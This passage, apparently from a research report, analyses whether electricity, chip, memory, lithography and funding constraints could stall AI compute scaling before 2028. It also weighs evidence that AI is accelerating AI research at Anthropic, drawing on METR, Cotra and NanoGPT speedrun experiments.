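A developer can also split one training run between several sites, which reduces the power needed at any one site but leaves the total unchanged. Each site processes different data, and the sites then combine their adjustments to the model. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* describes a design for a 10 GW run spread over a dozen sites, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

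### How much training a gigawatt buys

The H100-equivalent, a common unit of computing power, is the output of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 10^15 operations per second. SynMax assumes about 916 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or about 1,090 watts each, so 1 GW supports about 916,000. AI chips use about 40% of a data centre's power, and the rest goes to other hardware, cooling and losses.

In a large training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Suppose they reach 40% of their top speed and the run lasts 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds:

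916,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.78 million ≈ 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP

The main uncertainty is the number of chips per megawatt. Epoch AI's estimates for the three largest sites imply roughly 600 to 930 H100-equivalents per megawatt once cooling is counted, which gives 1.9 to 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP. Newer chips should provide more computing power per megawatt. Goldman Sachs assumes that each package of Nvidia's Rubin chips uses 3,000 watts, plus 20% for overheads, so 1 GW would run about 278,000 packages. Their combined computing power would exceed SynMax's figure if each package did the work of more than 3.3 H100s, which it should.

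The same sum run backwards gives the power for a 90-day run of a given size:

| Training run | H100-equivalents needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 35 MW |
| 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.3 million | 1.4 GW |
| 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 16 million | 17.5 GW |

The last two rows show the training runs that Nesov thought developers might have enough chips for in 2026 and 2028. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with smaller runs than the one in the first row. That run needs only about one twenty-eighth of a one-gigawatt site, so a lack of electricity for the final training run did not keep those models small.

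### Why the final run gets only a share

Training, experiments and inference each accounted for roughly a third of AI's power demand in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, based on the total power the company has disclosed. A third of those could do about 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, but that third also has to cover smaller models, RL and failed runs. A single run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 2% of OpenAI's total compute over three months.

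A developer that got no new power could therefore still make its next final training run several times bigger by taking chips away from customers or researchers. This would reduce its revenue or slow its search for better methods. A power shortage would probably lead to usage limits, higher prices and slower research well before it made the largest training runs smaller.

### Could power stop progress by the end of 2027?

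People who think AI scaling could stall before 2028 often point to how much electricity future models will need. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the power-industry research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. It assumes that each year training compute grows four- to fivefold, chips become about 40% more efficient, and runs get 10% to 20% longer. At the middle of each range, power has to grow by a factor of 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8, each year. The published range is 2.2 to 2.9. The report projects demand, and Epoch AI says it did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power.

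The power needed in 2027 is much lower. The largest runs used a little over 100 MW in August 2025. At those growth rates, they would need roughly 0.7 to 1.3 GW by the end of 2027. In November 2026, New Carlisle already had about 1,037 MW for its computing equipment and SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 946 MW. Epoch AI estimates these figures largely from cooling equipment visible in satellite images. It warns that a site's real cooling capacity could be twice or half its model's estimate, though the model was almost exactly right in the two cases where the true figure was known. An error of that size at one site would not change the conclusion, because several others are close to a gigawatt.

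The timing of new data-centre capacity matters more than the total amount. A model released by December 2027 probably has to start its final pretraining run by that summer, so a site that opens in October 2027 would be too late for it. Many of the delays SynMax found are at sites due in late 2027, so they would mostly affect models released in 2028.

The computing capacity of the largest single site is growing more slowly, even on the builders' own timetable. Epoch AI found that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024, reaching a projected 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 in July 2026. The next record on its list is 2 million at a Google site called Goodnight in October 2027. On the old trend, the record would have more than quadrupled in those 15 months. Other developers are catching up, and Epoch AI's list shows sites used by Meta and OpenAI each reaching about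 1 million in autumn 2026.

SpaceX could break the record sooner. In November, Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (*Elon Is Doing It Again*, 2026) counted 3.6 GW under construction and thought the company's plan for about 13 GW in 2027 was possible. Its plans deserve some caution, though. Elon Musk said on 29 November that a new grid link would give Colossus 2 almost 1 GW more, but the utility has not confirmed any such figure, and its last documented approval gave the amount only as above 100 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026).

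The best argument that a lack of power could cause a stall is that serving customers will use up the electricity. Suppose a developer got no new power in 2027 and inference grew from a third of its compute to two thirds. Training and experiments would have to share half as much compute as before. That would slow research, but newer chips do about 40% more work with the same power, and the developer could still do a final training run far above 10^26 FLOP. This scenario also requires a year with no new power, while even Goldman's cautious forecast has US data-centre capacity more than doubling between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027.

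Electricity alone is therefore very unlikely to cause a stall before 2028. Power looks harder to secure during 2028, because at the same growth rates training runs would need about 1.5 to 3.7 GW by the end of that year. No site running today could supply that, so developers will need either to have the late sites open or to train across several sites at once.

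## Chips, memory and the money to buy them

Chipmakers could not keep up with orders in 2026, and they expect shortages to last for years. But supply can still grow quickly during a shortage. Scaling would stop only if chip output stopped growing or buyers ran out of money. Money could run out much faster, because a lender can change its mind in a week, while a chip factory takes years to build.

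### What goes into an AI chip

An AI chip such as Nvidia's B300 is several pieces of silicon in one package. The logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to it hold the model's parameters and feed them to the logic die fast enough to keep it busy. A thin layer of silicon with dense wiring connects the two. Joining them this way is called advanced packaging, and the leading version is CoWoS, from the Taiwanese company TSMC.

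A few companies control all of this. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs that it cuts into dies, and also does the packaging. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the HBM. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on logic and memory wafers.

Epoch AI estimates that a chip's logic die is finished about 16 weeks before the chip ships and packaged about eight weeks before. A chip that ships on 1 April 2027 therefore contains a die finished around 10 December 2026. Final pretraining runs for 2027 models probably have to start by that summer, so most of the chips for them already exist or are in production.

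### Wafers

In 2025 the world produced roughly 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of them. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. If AI companies needed more wafers, they could outbid phone makers.

AI chips are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, a newer generation of manufacturing. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI will take about 86% of that capacity by 2027. After that, there will be little capacity left to take from other products, so growth will depend mostly on new capacity.

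One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips requires about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the memory used to build HBM, according to Kandek's (2026) notes on an interview with Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. Installing 20 GW of these chips worldwide in a year would take about 1.2 million logic wafers, over a third of the 2025 supply. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP, which the previous section put at 35 MW, would take only about 2,000 logic wafers if it used Rubin chips.

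TSMC is expanding as fast as it can. It expects 2026 sales to be 44% higher than in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment this year, and is converting 5-nanometre production lines to 3-nanometre ones. UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026) reports that TSMC expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027.

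New chip factories will come too late for the AI models of 2027. TSMC's second Arizona plant should start production in the third quarter of 2027, so its first AI chips could ship in late October at the earliest. More 3-nanometre plants in Tainan and Japan should start in 2028.

TSMC also has to guess how much of the demand is real. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei joked that every customer tells him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". Customers are optimistic about their own growth, and they can't all be right, so TSMC checks on the construction of their data centres to make sure its chips won't end up in storage.

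### Packaging

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but TSMC has expanded it quickly. The company's capacity for CoWoS, its advanced packaging technology, was about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites estimates by the research firm TrendForce that capacity will reach 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026, and that the gap between supply and demand will narrow from about 20% to 10% over the year.

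Wei was less relaxed in July, when he told analysts that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He also said he welcomed a competing technique because it would take some of the load off TSMC. A 10% gap is enough to hold customers back, so he and TrendForce may both be right. But packaging capacity has nearly doubled in a year, so a shortage of it is unlikely to halt scaling.

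### Memory

Memory became the scarcest input for AI chips during 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to remain a bottleneck through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, about twice the 141 in the older H200. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in these chips also takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, so making more of it leaves less memory for phones and PCs.

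SK hynix has nearly half of the HBM market. In October SK hynix (2026) forecast that the memory shortage would last through 2030. Demand for its HBM is twice what it can deliver, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026).

Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that the company considers its output "effectively sold out" for three years, including volumes it is still negotiating. Signed long-term contracts with 14 large customers cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. If AI spending fell, the rest could quickly become available.

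SK hynix's revenue more than quadrupled in a year, and much of the increase came from higher prices. Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026) reports that the company's DRAM prices rose by a high-twenties percentage in the third quarter alone. Output is also growing. The company expected to sell about 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter and to have its M15X plant at full production by the end of the year.

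High memory prices reduce the amount of compute a developer can buy with the same money. Epoch AI found that memory's share of the cost of AI chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. At that share, a 28% rise in memory prices would raise component costs by about 18%. Nvidia has large enough profit margins to absorb that increase, but it may choose not to.

### The machines that print the chips

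A chip factory can't expand without lithography machines. ASML (2026) has capacity to make about 65 standard EUV lithography machines this year. In July it planned to increase that capacity by 30% in 2027, to about 85, and was studying another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110.

At the time, TSMC's finance chief said he foresaw no bottlenecks to the company's expansion. Three months later, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, according to RTTNews' *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026). The first phase of ASML's new site in Eindhoven won't be complete until 2029, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). Until then, the company will sell faster models and upgrade machines that customers already own.

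Producing one gigawatt of AI chips a year takes about 3.5 EUV machines, according to Kandek's notes. Chipmakers had about 300 of these machines in use in March 2026. Producing 20 GW a year would take 70 of them, less than a quarter, but 100 GW a year would take 350. Dylan Patel therefore expects ASML, which makes the machines, to be the main constraint on AI compute by 2030. Kandek estimates that production could reach at most about 200 GW a year by then, and only if every machine were used for AI chips.

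Epoch AI estimates that a new machine takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, plus time to install it and get it working well, so one ordered today would come too late to affect the models of 2027.

### Each step takes longer than the last

Epoch AI argues that these waits will slow the growth of compute well before anyone hits an absolute limit. When a developer needed a few hundred chips, it could rent them the same week. To get ten times more, it had to buy its own, and beyond that it needed new buildings, power plants and finally chip factories:

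| What the developer needs | Investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

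Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of waiting. Investors don't know whether a much larger investment will pay off, so they prefer to fund one step and see what it earns before deciding on the next. A longer wait therefore delays every later decision.

A company whose compute grows 2.2-fold a year, as OpenAI's did, takes about 2.9 years to grow tenfold. If each of the next two tenfold increases took a year longer than the one before, annual growth would fall to 1.8-fold and then to 1.6-fold. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 on the old trend, and that longer waits would delay this to about 2035.

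Events in 2026 support only half of the argument. The dates for ASML's new site and TSMC's new plants show that the waits are real, but buyers aren't pausing to see what each step earns. They have signed memory contracts lasting up to five years, and some have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's production lines and EUV machines. TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion. Paying for several steps at once lets companies avoid some of the delay, but they will lose far more if the returns disappoint.

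The argument also concerns a developer's total compute, and the compute used for training can grow faster than that total. Epoch AI expected training runs to keep using five times more compute each year for another year or two, because developers could give training a larger share of their chips.

### Nesov's slowdown

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov calculates that the compute of the largest training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year from 2022 to 2026. Most of that growth came from budgets, which grew about 2.35-fold a year. The rest came from cheaper compute, with the amount a dollar buys growing about 1.4-fold a year. A leading system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. At the same pace, one would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

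Nesov considers the 2028 price borderline affordable and the 2030 price impossible to afford unless AI earns a company about a trillion dollars a year. Otherwise, budgets stop growing sometime between 2027 and 2029, and compute grows only through the 1.4-fold improvement. Repeating the growth in compute from 2022 to 2028 would then take until about 2050.

A commenter on the post predicted a milder slowdown, based on the supply of chips. Each year, chips were improving 1.35-fold, production of AI chips was growing 1.65-fold, and the share of chips used in the largest run was growing 1.5-fold, so the largest run's compute was growing about 3.3-fold. The commenter expected this to fall to about 1.56-fold a year in the long run, because the share can't grow forever and production will slow once AI chips have taken up the capacity of the advanced factories. Others pointed out that Nvidia could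 cut its prices, but Nesov replied that giving up its whole margin would save less than three of the 22 years.

Nesov's forecast has held up well so far. It expected a system as powerful as about 1.1 million H100 chips in 2026, matching Epoch AI's projection for Colossus 2. The 2028 system would have to be as powerful as 15 million. But the timetable for the next record site, described in the previous section, implies growth of only about 1.6-fold a year, so the largest single site may fall behind Nesov's trend even before the money runs short.

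### Who is paying

Spending has so far grown faster than Nesov expected. Fortune reported in October that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is up to $740 billion, about 1.8 times the $410 billion that Tom's Hardware gives for 2025. Amazon's budget alone is larger than the price of Nesov's 2028 system, though it has to cover many sites and much besides AI. The 2030 system would cost more than all four companies combined are spending this year.

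These four companies and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web in October. The total includes energy contracts, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. According to the same report, the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that their capital spending exceeds the cash their businesses bring in. They can cover the gap with savings, loans or new shares, but can no longer raise their spending out of income alone.

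AI would have to earn roughly a trillion dollars a year to justify this spending if the four companies kept spending $740 billion a year and everything they bought lasted five years. They would eventually have to replace $740 billion of worn-out equipment every year, and also pay for electricity, staff and interest. The true figure is lower because buildings last longer than five years and some of the spending isn't for AI. But that revenue would only keep spending level, and Nesov's scenario needs spending to keep growing.

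The chipmakers' record sales are good evidence that their customers were willing to spend in 2026, since TSMC's revenue is its customers' cost. Those sales don't show whether AI will earn that much or whether the customers will get their money back.

### What would make lenders and shareholders stop

How long the chips last matters more to a lender than the interest rate. If $100 billion of chips are financed at 6% and last five years, they lose $20 billion in value a year and incur $6 billion in interest in the first year, for a first-year cost of $26 billion. At 9% interest, that cost rises to $29 billion. If the rate stays at 6% but the chips become obsolete after three years, it rises to about $39 billion.

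Old chips are holding their value for now. In March, Patel argued that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier. That makes chips good collateral, but only while the shortage lasts. If demand for AI fell, borrowers would lose income just as their chips lost value, and lenders would probably all reduce lending at once.

Investors are already nervous. In October, Samsung forecast that its quarterly profit would rise by more than 780%, and its shares fell because investors had hoped for more. SK hynix's finance chief, Kim Woo-hyun, acknowledged that large customers are looking harder at their projects' returns and at when to invest. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), the market analyst Zavier Wong says the biggest buyers might slow down because of funding costs or because AI labs slow the development of new models.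 A long safety pause could therefore lead to a shortage of money if investors decided they had paid for chips nobody would use.

Weak sales of AI services would be the most serious trigger for a funding crisis, because they would undermine every other reason to keep lending. A developer that depends on outside money for compute might then have to cut its experiments within months. But owners of existing chips would still want to rent them out, so a crisis in 2027 would probably hurt the weaker developers first and leave the strongest with cheaper compute. It would affect the supply of new chips mostly in 2028 and later.

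### The delay between chips

Even with unlimited chips and money, the size of a training run would be limited. Training adjusts a model's parameters in steps, and each step has to finish before the next begins. Within a step, signals pass through the model's layers in order, and chips have to exchange results along the way. Adding chips spreads out the arithmetic but can't remove these delays.

A rough calculation shows how far away the limit is. If each step involves 400 exchanges in a row, at 10 microseconds each, a step takes at least 4 milliseconds and a 90-day run has room for about 1.9 billion steps. At 4 million tokens per step, the model can process about 7,800 trillion tokens. With 20 tokens per parameter, the run would use about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, hundreds of times more than the one Nesov imagined for 2028. Different assumptions could easily change this estimate tenfold in either direction,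 but even a tenfold reduction would not bring the limit forward to 2027.

### Slower growth and no growth

Most forecasts of a compute shortage are forecasts of slower growth. The table sets the compute of the largest training run at the end of 2026 to 100 and shows what each rate would mean if it began immediately:

| Case | Growth per year | End of 2027 | End of 2029 | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
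| Nesov's trend for 2022 to 2026 | 3.55-fold | 355 | 4,474 | 1.8 years |
| The commenter's long-run estimate | 1.56-fold | 156 | 380 | 5.2 years |
| Nesov's slowdown, with flat budgets | 1.4-fold | 140 | 274 | 6.8 years |
| No growth | none | 100 | 100 | never |

If budgets stay flat, the compute used in the largest training run still nearly triples in three years. But under the scaling law, each equal improvement requires multiplying compute by the same factor or a slightly larger one, so progress that used to take less than two years would take almost seven.

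If scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose only with the logarithm of training compute, and compute grew 1.4-fold a year, scores would rise by about 27% of the usual gain. That is 3.7 points a year, barely above the 3.5 points that would count as a stall. Any gain from better methods would add to that.

Only a sudden loss of funding, or an earthquake or blockade in Taiwan, where much of the world's advanced chipmaking is done, could bring growth in compute close to zero before 2028. For a loss of funding to do this in 2027, budgets would have to stop growing almost at once, and most of the contracts and construction suggest they will keep growing. The memory shortage will make compute more expensive, but it won't stop the supply from growing. Shortages of wafers and EUV machines are more likely to hold AI back from 2028 onwards, around when Nesov expects budgets to reach their limit.

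## Whether better methods can make up for slower growth in compute

If chips or money ran short and training compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, most further progress would have to come from better methods. But researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also need chips. A shortage could therefore slow progress both by limiting the size of training runs and by reducing the number of discoveries. How much it slows discoveries depends on whether researchers need more compute every year to keep finding better methods at the same rate, or whether more research labour, including AI labour, can substitute for the extra compute.

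### A model in which methods slow down with compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that research depends on compute alone. Their model has two equations. The first is:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon at 50% success, C is training compute and A is the product of all the compute multipliers found so far, so A × C is effective compute. F is the function that turns effective compute into time horizon. The second equation gives the speed of discovery:

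dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, λ is how strongly discovery responds to it, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed E would improve methods by the same percentage every year, but when β is above zero, that percentage shrinks unless E keeps growing. In the long run, methods (A) improve at λ/β times the growth rate of E. The paper cites an estimate of about 0.95 for this ratio at OpenAI, so methods would improve almost as fast as experiment compute grows.

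Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months while OpenAI's research compute (training plus experiments) also grew at a steady rate. In the model, both can grow steadily only if each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. The time horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to compute's. If compute's growth rate halves, the time horizon doubles about every 14 months instead of every seven.

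Whitfill and colleagues estimated the delay using OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by The Information in 2025. They project that AI will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen during the slow years.

In those projections, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028, so we can infer almost nothing about 2027 from the delays. But the model does affect an estimate from the previous section, that compute growth of 1.4-fold a year would give about 27% of the usual progress, plus any gain from better methods. In this model, methods slow down in the same proportion as compute, so they add nothing to the 27%.

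### Is compute the only input?

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first equation on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes share the same training methods. If the equation is right, a given percentage increase in training compute should raise the time horizon by the same percentage in both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after a correction for models that had an inefficient mix of size and training text. The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. If that levelling off is real, the projected delay in reaching a one-week time horizon due to a compute slowdown grows from two years to seven.

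The test provides no evidence about the second equation, which is the relevant one here. Whitfill and colleagues chose that equation partly to keep the mathematics simple, and they acknowledge that using it means assuming AI cannot speed up its own development without more chips.

An appendix includes human researchers as an input to research, using an estimate that labour accounts for about two thirds of the input at OpenAI and compute for one third. Halving the growth rate of compute then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Including researchers changes the result so little partly because OpenAI's staff grows only about 1.6-fold a year.

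AI could increase research labour much faster than hiring can. By the appendix's figures, if compute growth fell from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year, research labour would have to grow about 11-fold a year to keep progress at its old pace. No company can hire that fast, but some people think AI has recently given Anthropic's researchers a boost of about that size.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

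Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that these included some models that advanced the frontier, and that much of the recent improvement came from algorithms. Models below 10^26 FLOP used at most about five times GPT-4's training compute. At the industry's usual rate, compute grows that much in one year, but these models came out more than three years after GPT-4.

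This is strong evidence that models can improve a lot without much larger training runs, though "most" allows exceptions. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives a guess, based on Anthropic's total supply of chips, that Claude Mythos Preview took around 10^27 FLOP, which would put it roughly on the long-term trend. The disclosure also leaves out experiments, and a company could keep its final runs small by using far more compute to work out how to do them well.

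METR's study of Anthropic is better evidence on what drives the improvement. METR worked with the company's data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 of its staff. Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, writes that by its main measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

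METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though METR called that number very uncertain. METR saw no sign that a lack of ideas, data, training compute or experiment compute would block further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

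If METR is right, the pace of progress at Anthropic doubled without a matching change in the growth of training compute, which contradicts the rule that progress and compute growth move together. The rule could still hold if Anthropic greatly increased its compute for experiments, since METR's statement covers only training compute.

Outsiders can't easily check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would harm the company commercially and show others how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but the public has to take the figure on trust.

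METR listed other reasons for doubt. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the speed-up is also smaller when Anthropic is compared with its competitors instead of its own past, so part of it may be Anthropic catching up.

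### From a doubled pace to researchers working ten times as fast

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the company's overall progress. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the Anthropic study. Her estimate has several steps, each with its own assumption.

The calculation assumes that AI caused the whole doubling in the rate of progress and that training compute kept growing at its old rate. Methods then have to improve at more than twice their old rate, because they are only one of the two sources of progress. If methods had supplied half of the progress, they must now supply three times as much as before, since compute still contributes 0.5 and methods must contribute 1.5 to reach a total of 2. If they had supplied two thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra estimates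 the factor at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the doubling and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Next, she assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally for finding better methods, and that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and compute. If compute stays fixed, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour, so her range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9.

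Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so maintaining the same speed-up takes more and more labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 to allow for this. Her figure means that every researcher does everything ten times as fast, including thinking and meetings, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

The result is sensitive to the first two steps. The table gives the speed-up in labour before the final adjustment. The row for a pace of 1.4 uses a lower estimate by Toby Ord, and the last column uses the two-thirds weight for labour from the appendix by Whitfill and colleagues.

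| Overall pace | Methods' share of earlier progress | Speed-up in methods | Labour speed-up, equal weights | Labour speed-up, two-thirds weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | half | 3 times | 9 times | 5.2 times |
| 2 times | two thirds | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 4 times |
| 1.4 times | half | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 2.4 times |
| 1.4 times | two thirds | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 2 times |

Cotra notes that the tenfold figure is close to what Anthropic's staff say. In informal polls, those using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because individual productivity is different from the company's productivity. In a post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa uses the amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge to argue that coding agents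 alone make individual researchers more than twice as fast. That estimate fits every row of the table, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them.

Cotra's calculation explains why researchers can become much faster while capability improves only modestly. If compute stays fixed, making researchers ten times as fast brings only about three times as many discoveries. But the calculation can't show that AI caused the acceleration, because it starts by assuming that.

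### Could the speed-up be a one-time jump?

Ord's estimate is lower because he treats Claude Mythos as a special case. Its training run was much larger than those of earlier Claude models, and larger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord finds that Anthropic's progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before, according to 80,000 Hours. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR relied mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, not on the test scores. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to challenge METR's result with public data but ended up convinced by it.

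Ord's objection is good, and Shlegeris's reply can't settle it for anyone who hasn't seen the redacted evidence. If Ord is right, more of the recent progress came from compute, and a compute shortage would slow progress more. But even progress at 1.4 times the old pace is far from a stall.

Another explanation is that RL has been rapidly catching up with pretraining. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that this would be a one-time gain, moving the long-term trend forward by less than a year. *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth in the time horizon at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It also expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 as RL took up a sizeable share of compute spending.

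This explains the acceleration of 2024 and early 2025 well, but METR compared Anthropic's latest year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. RL was already growing quickly then, so the baseline includes much of the catch-up. To explain a further doubling, RL would have had to grow even faster after October 2025. That's possible at Anthropic, which may have scaled up RL later than its competitors.

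Better RL tasks could also have helped. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale* (2025) argued that they were unlikely to push progress above trend, because companies had been improving them all along and the trend already reflected those improvements.

### What more thinking can do with the same chips

Even if AI has made Anthropic's researchers much faster, ten times as many ideas are of limited use if the team can test only as many as before. The square-root formula may therefore be too optimistic, because it lets extra labour make up for any shortage of experiments. AI systems that do research also need chips, so a chip shortage would limit both the experiments and the labour that is supposed to replace them.

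The best public evidence on this question comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. By March 2026, 36 contributors had cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. METR's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026) classified all 77 records and found four that credited an AI agent. All four were real improvements, but none involved a deep new idea. One agent found that a setting had been having no effect for months, which no one had noticed.

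METR (2026) then compared agents with people by cost. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person below that budget and less above it. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that a 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500.

METR gave six models up to $10,000 each. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR checked them. GPT-5.5 found an improvement of about 1%, which gave it an expenditure horizon of $2,300, and Opus 4.8 found one of about 1.5%, which gave it a horizon of $3,300. These horizons depend heavily on how much a person is assumed to need to spend for a 1% improvement. Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120 if that cost is only $1,000 and rises to $14,400 if it is $10,000. The competition's maintainer thought most of the agents'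 ideas were usable but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs. The two human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and one said the bottleneck was ideas. The agents relied more on experiments and less on thought than people did, though METR attributes much of this to its own set-up, which gave the agents constant access to 32 chips. The results also cover only agents working alone, whereas Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

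Newer models do much better. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models worked on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. Starting from a standard recipe that needed 3,290 steps, Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, which is 82% of the way to the human record of 2,600. GPT-5.5 got 8% of the way. Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared the models after the same number of experiments, so a better AI researcher can learn more from the same compute. But catching up with an existing record is easier than setting a new one, and no model found a fundamentally new method.

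Small experiments may also miss what matters at the frontier. In an earlier test, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents used about 14,000 chip-hours on some 10,000 runs. At 40% of the chips' top speed, that is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, or one five-thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. A company short of chips could still run huge numbers of such tests, but it might have to give up testing the most promising ideas at a large scale. Those large tests are valuable because, as *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports, new algorithms bring larger efficiency gains as models use more compute. Some methods would therefore help less if training runs stopped growing.

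In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, AI fully takes over its own development and compute is the only remaining limit on the pace, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

### What a shortage in 2027 would do

The proportional rule describes the long run, and it overstates how much a sudden shortage would slow progress in the first year. If compute stopped growing on 1 January 2027, researchers would still have all the chips they had in December. They would keep finding better methods, though the percentage rate of improvement would gradually fall.

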